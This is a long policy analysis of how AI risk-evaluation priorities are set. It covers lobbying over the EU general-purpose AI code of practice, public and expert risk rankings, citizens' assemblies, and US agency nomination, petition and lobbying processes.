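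This is CDT's strongest argument because it doesn't depend on how one reads the definition. A downstream company can and should test its own tool for bias, but the developer can fix the model once for all the tools built on it. A general test of the model might still miss a bias that appears only with a particular employer's forms and instructions, so testing at both levels would be more sensible than testing at only one.

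Several civil society organizations wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to protest the optional tier. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including some who had negotiated the Act, also told her of their "great concern". The lawmakers' view is some evidence of what Parliament wanted, but the Act was a compromise with national governments, so Parliament's negotiators alone can't settle what the final wording means. The academic study *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (December 2024) also listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks.

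### What Google and Microsoft asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say they have seen confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments, and that both companies used identical wording to ask the drafters to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk instead of a mandatory one. The third draft made it optional.

The content of the papers is based on documents, and anyone can confirm the change to the list by comparing the drafts. The two groups, which campaign against corporate influence, infer from this evidence that the companies coordinated and that their lobbying brought about the change.

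Some form of coordination is very likely, since two companies are unlikely to write the same sentence by chance. But they may not have worked together directly, because a trade association could have sent both of them a template. The shared wording is evidence of how the companies lobbied, but not of whether they influenced the drafters. Unlike the study of the Dodd-Frank rules, the investigation doesn't report that any of the companies' wording appeared in the text that followed.

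The drafters had other reasons to make the change, and other people were pressing them. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris in February. A week after Meta and Google criticized the code, Virkkunen promised at the same summit that it would not create "any extra burden". A letter from the US government calling the code too burdensome was reported at the end of April, so it probably came too late to affect the third draft.

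The developers' other requests are a better test, and they had mixed success. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues for the model developers' side and proposed several changes. It proposed taking harmful manipulation off the mandatory list, arguing that manipulation depends mostly on how somebody deploys a model, but the drafters kept it. It also proposed making outside assessment of models optional, but the final code generally requires it, with an exception for models similar to ones already judged safe. The paper opposed an early assessment of whether a developer's plans for each new model were adequate, and the drafters dropped that assessment.

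The paper argued for removing manipulation because the risk depends on the product built on the model, which was much the same reason the drafters gave for removing discrimination. The drafters would have removed manipulation too if they had applied that principle consistently, or if they had given developers whatever they wanted. They evidently thought that skill at persuasion is a frontier capability, which is plausible, since a more capable model can probably tailor its arguments better to each person.

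Discrimination then regained some ground between March and July, while the chairs worked on the final version in private. Anyone who credits Google and Microsoft with the March change should, by the same reasoning, credit the civil society groups and the eight lawmakers with the July one. Neither conclusion is certain, since each rests only on the drafters having moved in the direction one side wanted shortly after it complained.

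The drafters could have settled some of this themselves. They added short notes to the second draft explaining what they had changed and why, which is more than CAISI or the White House did, but they rarely identified whose comments prompted a change. The companies sent their papers to national governments, and the investigators had to obtain the papers privately.

### Whether developers were outnumbered

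In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission, in a private meeting, that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google was right, judging by attendance at the first general meeting, where about 40 of the 1,000 people would have come from model developers. In a vote among all participants, the others would have easily outvoted them.

Corporate Europe Observatory calls this a superficial reading, and the record supports that criticism. The 1,000 participants shared crowded meetings in which the Office chose from the most popular questions, while the developers talked to the chairs in small workshops. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, adds that the leading US companies had private meetings and that only they saw the latest text near the end of the process. A few people representing a developer in a small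 meeting can have more influence than several hundred academics in a webinar.

Participants also differed in how much time they could give, and many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. The European Writers' Council complained to Virkkunen of a "rushed procedure", and its secretary-general wrote down names from the screen during meetings because the Office would not supply a list of participants. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found civil society divided. Some groups alleged that American companies had privileged access, while others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow. Torchio and Goodger say the Commission mostly managed an inclusive process well, but that it became less open around the time of the third draft.

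The developers' biggest advantage may have been that the code is voluntary. The Commission needed companies to sign, whereas an American agency can impose a rule on a company that dislikes it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. One civil society representative told the investigators that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". The threat not to sign had limits, because a developer that refuses must still obey the Act and prove it in some other way. But a code that no major developer signed would have been an embarrassment, and advocacy groups could make no similar threat.

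The investigation also raised doubts about the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process, the firms Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with most of the large American technology companies. Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarized the written comments before the drafters used them.

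If so, the consultants could have affected which arguments the drafters noticed, as the software did for readers of the Action Plan submissions. But the investigators found no slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the two groups had taken the matter to the EU Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission could have avoided most of the suspicion by publishing the submissions next to the summaries.

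### The code since July 2025

The Commission and the national governments' AI Board approved the code, and on 1 August 2025 the Commission published the first list of signatories. The 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, according to Kroet (2025). Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the list of risks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

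The number of signatories has since risen and fallen. An earlier version of the Commission's list had 28 names besides xAI, and the current one, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21. Eight small organizations have left the list and one has joined, and the Commission gives no reason there. The large developers have all stayed, so the change probably makes little difference to safety. Meta is still missing, and so are the big Chinese developers, whose openly available models many European companies can download. The code's requirement to assess four risks doesn't bind them, though the Act does if they offer their models in the EU.

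The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Its work could matter as much as the drafting did, because the code lets each developer decide whether discrimination is specific to its model's capabilities, and a shared interpretation could settle that question for most of the industry. Civil society groups that do not sign the code have no obvious place in the taskforce's discussions.

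The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later, and it must wait until August 2027 to enforce them for models already on the market. These dates come from IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. The Office has therefore had only about four months in which it could challenge a developer for leaving out a risk.

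The list of risks has not changed. The chairs recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with advice from independent experts and other interested groups, and emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted a way for employees to report problems anonymously, after the final code left out the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Torchio and Goodger expect the next review by 2027 and want it to add discrimination to the list.

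## Asking a selected sample of the public to rank risks

The consultations described so far heard mostly from people who chose to take part. An evaluator could instead recruit a group that resembles the population and ask its members to rank risks, so that no company or campaign could gain influence by sending more letters. But the evaluator would also choose the question, the list of risks and the information people get before they answer, and any of these can change the ranking.

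### How 1,000 Americans ranked statements about AI

One attempt to do this for AI tests is *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which designs ways for the public to influence new technology. CIP ran the exercise with OpenAI in June 2023 to learn which harms from language models Americans wanted measured and reduced. It focused on evaluations because researchers can design a separate test for each concern people raise.

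CIP recruited 1,000 people to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and told them the process would inform decisions at leading AI companies. Only 4.1 percent of participants were 75 or older, about half that group's share of American adults, and CIP did not report matching participants by education, race or political party.

Over two weeks, participants used All Our Ideas, a survey website where people can vote on answers and add their own. They completed the sentence "I want to make sure..." about making AI safe for the public. CIP wrote 92 statements to start the voting, such as one that a language model should not pretend to be human. Participants contributed another 44 that passed moderation. Voters saw two statements at a time and picked the one they preferred.

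The 136 statements make 9,180 possible pairs, far more than anyone would sit through, so the website combined everybody's votes. It ranked statements by their wins and losses. In its simplest form, such a score is

priority score = 100 × wins / (wins + losses)

A statement that won 67 of 100 contests would score 67, and one that won as often as it lost would score 50. The score shows how often people preferred a statement, but not how strongly. Small differences between scores mean little. If each statement appeared in 150 contests, chance could move its score by about 8 points either way.

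The five highest scores and four of the five lowest were:

| Statement, shortened | Priority score |
|---|---|
| People understand AI and don't rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has fact-checking controls, detects hate speech and planned violence, and refuses harmful questions | 64 |
| People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 |
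| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how it works | 63 |
| People don't get too attached to chatbots as romantic partners or friends | 37 |
| Governments regulate AI models like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models are free to speak as they wish, as people are | 33 |
| Governments drop the regulations and let AI run wild | 20 |

CIP also sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. Human oversight, public understanding and governance came first. Misuse, which included scams, hacking, weapons and disinformation, ranked highest among the categories about actual dangers. Accuracy came next, followed by the risks of advanced AI, such as systems taking over. Complaints about overbearing regulation came last. CIP concluded that people care more about good governance than about any single risk.

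### How the organizers influenced the ranking

The wording of the question probably strongly influenced that conclusion. CIP wanted to know which harms to measure, but it asked people what they wanted to "make sure" of, which invites demands for rules and supervision. Broad aims also have an advantage when people choose between two statements, because few people will vote against using AI to help people, while a statement about one danger appeals mainly to those who worry about it. CIP acknowledged that the top concerns tended to go beyond what evaluations can cover.

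Participants wrote all five top statements. Citizens.is, which maintains the survey tool, takes this as evidence that the public expanded the experts' agenda. That may be right, but the participants' statements were also broader than many of CIP's own, and most combined several wishes.

The winning statement, for example, combines a call for people to understand AI with a warning against overreliance, so a vote for it could be a vote for either. CIP treated it as strong evidence that people were concerned about overreliance and recommended new tests for that risk. But the category on AI's cognitive effects, including the loss of critical thinking, ranked only twelfth of the 15. An evaluator could have split the statement in two and rerun the vote to find out which half people supported.

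Moderation affected the results too. CIP removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements it couldn't act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". An evaluator can't turn that view into a test, but removing it makes the public look more comfortable with AI than it is. Three years later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 percent of Americans said companies should stop developing powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety.

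The low score for emotional attachment to chatbots shows how quickly such a ranking can become outdated. In June 2023, few people had seen anyone form a close relationship with a chatbot. By 2025, parents were suing chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in their products. The remaining statement in the bottom five, about chatbots that repeat what the user will agree with, also scored 37. CIP's report seems to omit a "not" from this statement, so the score is hard to interpret if voters saw the same text.

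### What OpenAI promised and did

CIP called OpenAI a "committed audience". OpenAI had agreed to attend a discussion with participants and to consider and respond to the findings. It did not agree to adopt any of them.

The six participants in the discussion were volunteers whom CIP chose after calling the first few who responded to check that they were serious. They were probably more engaged than the average participant, and six people can't represent 1,000. But they could explain what "overreliance" meant to them, which can't be learned from a score. One woman who used ChatGPT daily feared that AI would weaken independent thinking, just as GPS had stopped people memorizing routes. Another participant worried that governments and other institutions would rely on AI for decisions until people lost control of their own lives.

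CIP recommended that companies monitor the effects of models after release, share data on how people use them, and build evaluations for overreliance. One test it suggested would measure how often users accept false information from a chatbot, compared with the same information from a person. A testing agenda could include this test, which came from a concern that a list of weapons and cyberattacks would leave out.

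OpenAI also sent the survey to some ChatGPT users. In its published reply, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and noted that its GPT-4 documentation already discussed the problem. It described other projects for collecting outside views, but did not promise a particular test or set a date. OpenAI therefore kept its promise, which was modest. *Collective Alignment* describes a team that OpenAI later formed to gather public input and use it in training models. That work concerns how models should behave, so people could influence it without having any say in which dangers OpenAI tests for.

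A government evaluator could promise to respond to the public's ranking and still decide for itself which risks to test for. For example, it could commit in advance to publishing, for each of the ten highest-ranked risks, whether it will test for the risk and why. People would then know how the evaluator used their ranking, even if it rejected most of it.

### What the EPA learned from comparing experts with the public

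The more basic objection to public rankings is that most people know little about the risks. The EPA looked into this in *Unfinished Business* (1987), for which about 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems on four kinds of risk: cancer, other health effects, damage to nature, and effects on welfare such as damaged buildings. They ranked the problems within each kind but didn't try to combine the four rankings.

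In a 1987 EPA Journal article, Frederick Allen compared their judgments with a ranking of 15 problems from Roper Organization polls taken from 1984 to 1986. The comparison is rough because the categories don't line up exactly.

| Problem | EPA experts | Public rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Medium or low risk | 1 |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium or low risk | 3 |
| Outdoor air pollution | High or medium risk | 4 |
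| Pesticides on food | High or medium risk | 7 |
| Indoor air pollution | High risk to health | 10 |
| Global warming | High risk to nature and welfare | 15 |

The experts had more information, and some of their findings surprised even them. Allen also cited research showing that people overestimate dramatic, well-publicized causes of death and underestimate familiar ones. A waste dump has someone to blame and gets television coverage, while indoor air pollution comes from useful household products.

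Some of the gap came from a difference in values. The experts added up harm across the country and mostly ignored whether people had chosen a risk, could control it or bore it unequally. In the polls, 76 percent of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. Many people apparently understood that the danger was concentrated in a few places and still wanted the government to act.

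Global warming is a much stronger case for listening to experts. The public ranked it last in the mid-1980s, when few people had heard much about it. Allen predicted that people would rank it much higher if they knew more. An evaluator that set its agenda from those polls would have missed one of the most important risks on the list, and many AI dangers are just as unfamiliar now.

The task force also found that the EPA's priorities followed public opinion more closely than the experts' estimates of risk. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, problems that the experts considered low-risk, such as contamination from hazardous waste sites, received extensive federal resources, while indoor air pollution and pesticides received far less. Congress had contributed to this by having the EPA work under a dozen or so laws with different standards, which left it little freedom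 to move money toward the greater risks. Today's AI evaluators are bound by few such laws, so they could act on a new ranking much faster.

People who wanted every environmental protection to pass a cost-benefit test soon used the comparison in political arguments, although the task force had said that risk was only one of several factors in setting priorities.

### Giving people the facts first

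If people rank risks badly because they lack information, an agency can supply it before asking. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for this. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a trial of the method on 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school. Experts define the risks and choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths, the worst plausible accident and how well scientists understand the danger. They then summarize each risk briefly in a standard format, so that people can compare a bus crash with an infectious disease.

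A typical session takes most of a day:

1. Each person reads the summaries and ranks the risks alone.
2. Each person ranks the attributes by importance. The organizers use those answers to calculate a second ranking, and the person thinks about why it differs from the first.
3. A small group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
4. Each person makes a final private ranking, which can depart from the group's.

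*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) evaluated the method with 218 professional risk managers. Their rankings were similar from person to person and from group to group, even when they disagreed about which attributes of the risks mattered most. Because the participants were professionals, the result doesn't show that ordinary people would agree as closely.

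In *Ecological Risk Ranking*, Willis and colleagues (2004) repeated the exercise with 23 laypeople and ten hazards in an imaginary Midwestern county. The average correlation between two participants' rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, rose from 0.39 at the start to 0.87 at the end. Willis and colleagues suggest that the summaries and discussion corrected misconceptions and helped people clarify what they valued.

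Group pressure could also have produced some of that agreement. A person's final ranking depended much more on the group's ranking (a regression coefficient of 0.84) than on the person's own first ranking (0.17). Those figures are consistent with people being persuaded by good arguments, but also with people giving in to the group. The agreement also doesn't show that the rankings were accurate, because everyone read the same summaries and an error in one of them would have moved everybody in the same direction.

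Researchers later held three workshops on homeland security, in which 26 people ranked ten hazards. The participants generally put natural disasters above terrorist attacks, which fits the larger losses that natural disasters cause in an average year. But the three groups ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion first, third and sixth. Participants disagreed about how likely it was, and they couldn't settle this from the summaries because the experts' own estimates varied enormously.

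Morgan and colleagues found less agreement on risks with highly variable outcomes, and an AI system escaping human control is that kind of risk. A group might rank it first or tenth depending on whether its members thought it would ever happen. An evaluator would learn more by telling people to assume a stated probability and asking how bad the outcome would be, then repeating the question with a higher probability.

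*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared this kind of workshop with a nationally representative survey on homeland security risks. The workshop rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. But workshops are small, and good risk summaries take a lot of work. The homeland security team reviewed more than 400 reports and publications to write ten summaries. An AI evaluator would have to revise its summaries whenever new models changed the risks, and whoever wrote them would have considerable influence over the rankings.

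A ranking also leaves out the reasons. *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental* (Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck, 2000), a progress report to the EPA, argued that decision makers need a description of where participants agreed, where they disagreed and which risks caused trouble. On the nuclear question, an average rank of about third would have hidden the most useful finding, that people disagreed about the facts.

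### What surveys show about AI

Surveys can reach far more people than workshops but give them much less information. From 24 to 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

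Democrats and Republicans showed similar support for human control and for protecting workers, which is useful to an evaluator that has to survive a change of government. But an evaluator still has to turn these goals into tests. It can check whether an agent resists being shut down, which bears on human control. It can also check whether a model can do an accountant's work, but not whether employers will then dismiss accountants.

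A Quinnipiac University poll offered a narrower choice the same month. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Officials might put misuse first if they saw only this result, or loss of control if they saw only the AP-NORC result. The two polls don't conflict, because someone can worry more about misuse and still consider human control essential.

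The general level of worry also varies by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

Studies comparing the public with AI experts don't show that either group is simply more worried. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites research in which American voters considered society-wide AI risks both more likely and more damaging than experts did. Yet experts' own estimates can be alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants can read one another's anonymous reasons after each round and revise their answers. The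 specialists put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10 percent for 18 of the risks if governments and companies took no new precautions. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold, counted as a catastrophe.

The specialists rated dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers as the most severe, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They ranked overreliance 20th by severity, but eighth when asked which risks concerned them most. CIP's participants had put a statement about overreliance first. The gap shows the kind of harm that an expert list would leave near the bottom, but it doesn't prove that either group is wrong, because the two exercises used different questions more than two years apart. Some of the experts' main worries, like the public's, also lie outside what model tests can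 measure, such as how recklessly companies are racing each other.

### Making a sample match the population

Pollsters rarely get a sample that exactly matches the population, so they weight the responses, counting people from underrepresented groups more and people from overrepresented groups less.

Suppose an evaluator surveys 100 people, of whom 80 have a university degree and 20 don't. In the population, 40 percent have a degree and 60 percent don't. Scams are the top worry for 24 of the 80 graduates and 12 of the 20 others, so the unweighted result is 36 percent. To match the population, each graduate gets a weight of 40/80 = 0.5 and each non-graduate a weight of 60/20 = 3. The corrected result is

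(24 × 0.5 + 12 × 3) / 100 = 48 percent

The correction has a cost, because 20 people now determine 60 percent of the result. Statisticians estimate the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (80 × 0.25 + 20 × 9) = 50

The 100 answers are therefore only as precise as 50. Real surveys lose precision in the same way. A simple random sample of 2,140 people would have a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9, equivalent to a simple random sample of roughly 1,140.

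Weighting corrects only for traits that pollsters have measured. If the 20 non-graduates answered because somebody had recently cheated them, giving them more weight would make the result worse. For the same reason, an evaluator can't make the replies to an open call for comments representative by weighting them, because people who write in differ from their neighbors in how much they care, which a census doesn't measure. AP-NORC reduces the problem by starting with a panel recruited through random selection. CIP's matching on four traits protects less against it, especially as people who enjoy online surveys may also be unusually comfortable with technology.

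### Informed panels that resemble the public

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy* (2005) proposed recruiting a representative sample of the public for US rulemaking and giving them information. Cuéllar, a law professor, read thousands of comments on three federal rules about financial privacy, nuclear regulation and campaign finance. Members of the public sent a substantial share of the comments on some of these rules. Their comments nearly always raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal task, including some that interest groups had not raised.

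But interest groups wrote much more sophisticated comments, and agencies accepted suggestions from sophisticated comments more often, even after Cuéllar controlled for who sent them. A later study of SEC rules by Du and colleagues, which also controlled for this, found no clear effect of sophistication. If Cuéllar is right, agencies can reject an ordinary person's good point because of how it is written. He argued that agencies should recruit representative members of the public and consult them once they understand the issue, so that regulators learn how an informed public reacts to a rule.

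Organizers of citizens' assemblies select members at random in a way that reflects the population, and the members hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland over four full days. The organizers aimed for a panel as representative as practical limits allowed. Attending four days in person is hard for a parent or a shift worker, and those who accept may differ from those who refuse. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the government set up a permanent assembly on AI and society. A permanent body could revisit its priorities as models change, but its members might become insiders unless organizers replaced them regularly.

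Even a random panel can leave out small groups. A community that makes up 5 percent of the population has a 28 percent chance of having nobody on a panel of 25 (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). Organizers can reserve places for particular groups, but they have to decide which ones. They can also run several panels on the same question. If the panels rank the same risks at the top, the result probably doesn't depend on who was selected. If they disagree, the evaluator should look for the reason.

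*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to developing norms about safety and responsibility but not to diagnosing technical incidents. Diagnosis takes specialized knowledge, often has to happen quickly, and may involve information that is dangerous to share. The same limits apply to a testing agenda. A panel can judge whether mass manipulation deserves as much attention as a rare but deadly attack without seeing sensitive details, but it isn't equipped to determine which laboratory step a model helps a beginner complete. An evaluator who explained the step well enough for the panel to judge might reveal part of the method.

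## Petitions and nominations: asking an agency to examine one thing

Some agencies let outsiders ask them to examine one particular thing. By contrast, a panel can rank only the risks on the organizers' list, and people who comment on a draft rule are responding to something officials have already decided to regulate. The nearest model for AI testing is the National Toxicology Program (NTP), which tests chemicals and other substances for the US health department and takes suggestions from anyone about what to test. Federal agencies that write rules must also accept petitions for new ones.

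### How the toxicology program chooses substances

The program has far more candidates than it can test. The National Toxicology Program's *Summary Minutes* (1996) record a staff scientist's estimate, given at a board meeting that year, that about 8,000 chemicals in commerce still needed testing and that 5 to 10 percent of them caused cancer in people. The program's main cancer test exposes rats and mice to a substance for two years. It started 13 of these studies in 1996, and at that rate testing all 8,000 chemicals would take about 600 years.

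According to the National Toxicology Program's *Nomination of Substances for Toxicological Studies* (2006), private citizens, unions, companies, academics and state agencies may nominate a substance for study, although most nominations come from federal agencies. Nominators should name the substance, recommend particular studies and give a reason. The program also asks for background on production, human exposure and earlier research, but considers nominations without it.

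A nomination then goes through six steps:

1. Staff check whether scientists have already studied the substance enough, whether a study is under way, and whether the program has previously judged it a low priority.
2. A committee from several federal agencies reviews the nomination.
3. The program publishes a preliminary recommendation in the Federal Register and asks for comments and further data.
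4. A board of scientific advisers discusses it at a public meeting.
5. The program's executive committee recommends studying the substance, not studying it for now, or waiting for more information.
6. A project team designs the studies and runs them as time and money permit.

The public can therefore comment before the program chooses its tests. In March 2007, for example, the National Toxicology Program (2007) published nine nominations in one notice, along with its preliminary recommendations. The program also keeps nominators informed and sends them the results.

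The fact sheet calls possible harm to people from current or probable future exposure the "overriding factor," and it describes no scoring formula. The program also favors studies that help predict the effects of other substances. For example, there are hundreds of dyes related to benzidine, and staff expected that studying a few well-chosen ones would show which of the others were likely to cause cancer.

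*Chemicals Nominated to the NTP for In-Depth Toxicological Evaluation* lists nominations to the National Toxicology Program from 1988 to 2001, and two of them show how the screening works. A private individual nominated benzene in 1991, although the program had already published clear evidence that it caused cancer in rats and mice. The individual later withdrew the nomination. The United Automobile Workers nominated bisphenol A diglycidyl ether, an industrial chemical, because of the amounts in workplaces. The program referred the chemical to the EPA, which can require manufacturers to test it.

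The National Toxicology Program's current web form, *Provide Input*, asks what prompted the concern and how people come into contact with the substance. The program prefers requests with "a visible path to achieving actionable outcomes". This saves money on studies nobody would use, but it could disadvantage requests about dangers that no agency yet regulates. The form also states that considering a request does not commit the government to anything.

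A nomination form costs little to run. In its clearance request, *Nominate to NTP and NTP Tox21 Assay Nomination Forms*, the National Institutes of Health expected about 50 nominations, each taking five minutes to submit. It put the yearly federal cost of this form and a second one at about $5,200. That estimate probably excludes the tests and most of the time scientists spend reviewing nominations.

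### How often the public's nominations lead to a study

From 1980 to 1996, the National Cancer Institute sent the program 246 nominations, 36 percent of the total, and private individuals sent 125. These figures imply a total of about 680, so individuals sent about 18 percent. One board member said the program studies only a small fraction of the chemicals people nominate. The minutes don't show how many of the individuals' nominations led to a study.

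They do show that the NCI had much more success than everyone else combined. It had nominated 73 percent of the chemicals that were then in long-term studies. Other nominators sent 64 percent of the nominations and accounted for 27 percent of those studies, so the ratio between the two success rates was roughly

(73/36) / (27/64) ≈ 4.8

NCI nominations were almost five times as likely as other nominations to be in a long-term study at the time. This figure is rough because it compares 16 years of nominations with the studies under way in one year.

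The NCI had an advantage because long-term studies mainly test for cancer, its specialty, and because it prepared its nominations thoroughly. A working group from 14 agencies reviewed the candidates, and a contractor could run short laboratory tests to fill in missing data. A private citizen has an equal right to nominate a substance but can't pay for any of that. An AI evaluator could narrow this gap by having its own staff spend a day researching any promising nomination before the review.

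The program doesn't rely on nominations alone. By 1996 its staff were searching 86 databases for candidates and reviewing lists of chemicals found in human tissue. Even so, one board member worried that the focus on cancer would lead the program to neglect harm to reproduction and the nervous system. An AI evaluator that took most of its suggestions from security agencies could similarly overlook harms that aren't security threats.

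### Aspartame, from nomination to result

In 1991 a private individual nominated aspartame, an artificial sweetener, because so many people consumed it. By 2001 the program had completed a short animal study and assessed effects on the nervous system. It had also selected aspartame for tests in transgenic mice, whose altered genes make them likely to develop tumors sooner than ordinary mice.

The program reported in 2005 that mice fed a diet of up to 5 percent aspartame for nine months showed no evidence of cancer from it. The scientists cautioned that this type of mouse was new to such testing and might not be sensitive enough to reveal an effect. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, citing limited evidence from other research.

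The nominator got an answer, but it took 14 years and didn't settle the dispute over aspartame. The program might have tested aspartame without the nomination, since the sweetener was already controversial. Anyone could follow the nomination's progress, because the program's list gives the source, reason and status of each nomination, though it identifies members of the public only as "Private Individual". The program later put the same information in a searchable database, according to an appendix to its Report on Carcinogens.

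### Petitions for new rules

Nobody can sue the toxicology program simply for declining a nomination, but petitions for rules have more legal force. The Administrative Procedure Act lets any interested person ask an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. The agency must decide within a reasonable time and briefly explain a refusal, and a court can review the delay and the reasons. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's reasons for refusing a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and the agency then began to regulate them.

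*Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters, 2019) examines what happens to ordinary petitions. Walters collected all 290 petitions that three agencies, which regulate consumer products, road vehicles, and meat and poultry, received from 2000 to 2016. He recorded who sent each petition, what it requested, whether the agency replied and whether a rule followed. A research assistant coded a sample separately to check the results.

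Businesses and their trade associations sent 170 of the petitions, or 59 percent. They usually asked for small changes to existing rules, often to loosen them. Public interest groups mostly wanted stricter rules, and more than half of their petitions asked for new ones. The agencies answered 175 petitions and granted 63, which is 36 percent of those they answered and 22 percent of all petitions. Only 40 petitions led to a final rule during the study.

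Walters concludes that the agencies were largely even-handed. Among petitions that received an answer, public interest groups did about as well as individual companies. But they were less likely to get an answer at all, and combining the two stages changes the comparison:

| Petitioner | Petitions | Answered | Granted, if answered | Granted, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry associations | 72 | 58% | 52% | 31% |
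| Single businesses | 98 | 69% | 34% | 23% |
| Public interest groups | 78 | 45% | 34% | 15% |
| Individuals | 41 | 73% | 20% | 15% |

Industry associations got what they asked for about twice as often as public interest groups. Part of the gap comes from what they requested, since agencies preferred technical corrections whoever proposed them. Agencies may also have answered some of the outstanding petitions after the study ended. Public interest groups did better on other measures. When agencies granted petitions, they did so sooner for public interest groups than for businesses. After Walters adjusted for the type of request and the political situation, public interest groups were also the only petitioners more likely than individuals to see a final rule.

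A granted petition is better evidence of influence than the matches between public submissions and the AI Action Plan, because few people petition for something an agency already intends to do. There are exceptions. Walters notes that an agency may encourage a petition to give itself political cover. In 2017, electric utilities asked the Trump administration's EPA to loosen its coal ash rule, and the agency agreed within four months.

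Petitions rarely transform an agency's agenda, because agencies mostly use them to repair existing rules. Requests from individuals or public interest groups for ambitious new restrictions succeeded about 16 percent of the time. Successful petitions can also take years. Justine May petitioned in January 2000 because the tires on her recreational vehicle kept blowing out under the weight of its built-in equipment. The road safety agency issued a rule on disclosing how much such vehicles can carry in December 2007.

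A duty to reply doesn't guarantee a quick or favorable answer. Half of the replies in Walters's data took more than 573 days, and the slowest took more than ten years. A federal court called the EPA's delay of nearly nine years on a petition to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos "egregious" and ordered it to decide. The EPA refused the petition in 2017.

Walters also warns that many small requests can distract an agency from larger problems, and that preparing petitions takes advocates' time away from seeking new laws. The three agencies may not be typical, and the EPA keeps no complete record of its petitions that would allow a comparison.

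### Lobbying before there is a proposal

Companies and advocacy groups can also approach officials privately, and an agency often has no duty to record these conversations before it proposes a rule. The research on toxic air rules showed that industry can dominate this stage. Susan Webb Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011) examines whether private contacts change what an agency proposes and whether they can stop a rule.

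Yackee studied 19 planned rules at seven agencies, most of them in the Department of Transportation. Each began with an early notice in which the agency described what it was considering and asked for comments. Yackee's team sampled 230 of the people and organizations that responded and interviewed 133 of them by phone. Of the 126 who answered the question about private contacts, 49 said they had talked to officials outside the written process. The team compared each early notice with the proposed rule, or with the notice withdrawing the plan, to see whether the agency had moved in the direction each person wanted.

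People with private contacts had an estimated 82 percent chance of the rule moving in the direction they wanted, compared with 58 percent for those without. The gap was about 41 percentage points for the seven rules that agencies withdrew and about 18 points for the 12 they completed. This suggests that private lobbying can keep an item off the agenda, but the estimate for withdrawn rules is based on only 41 people.

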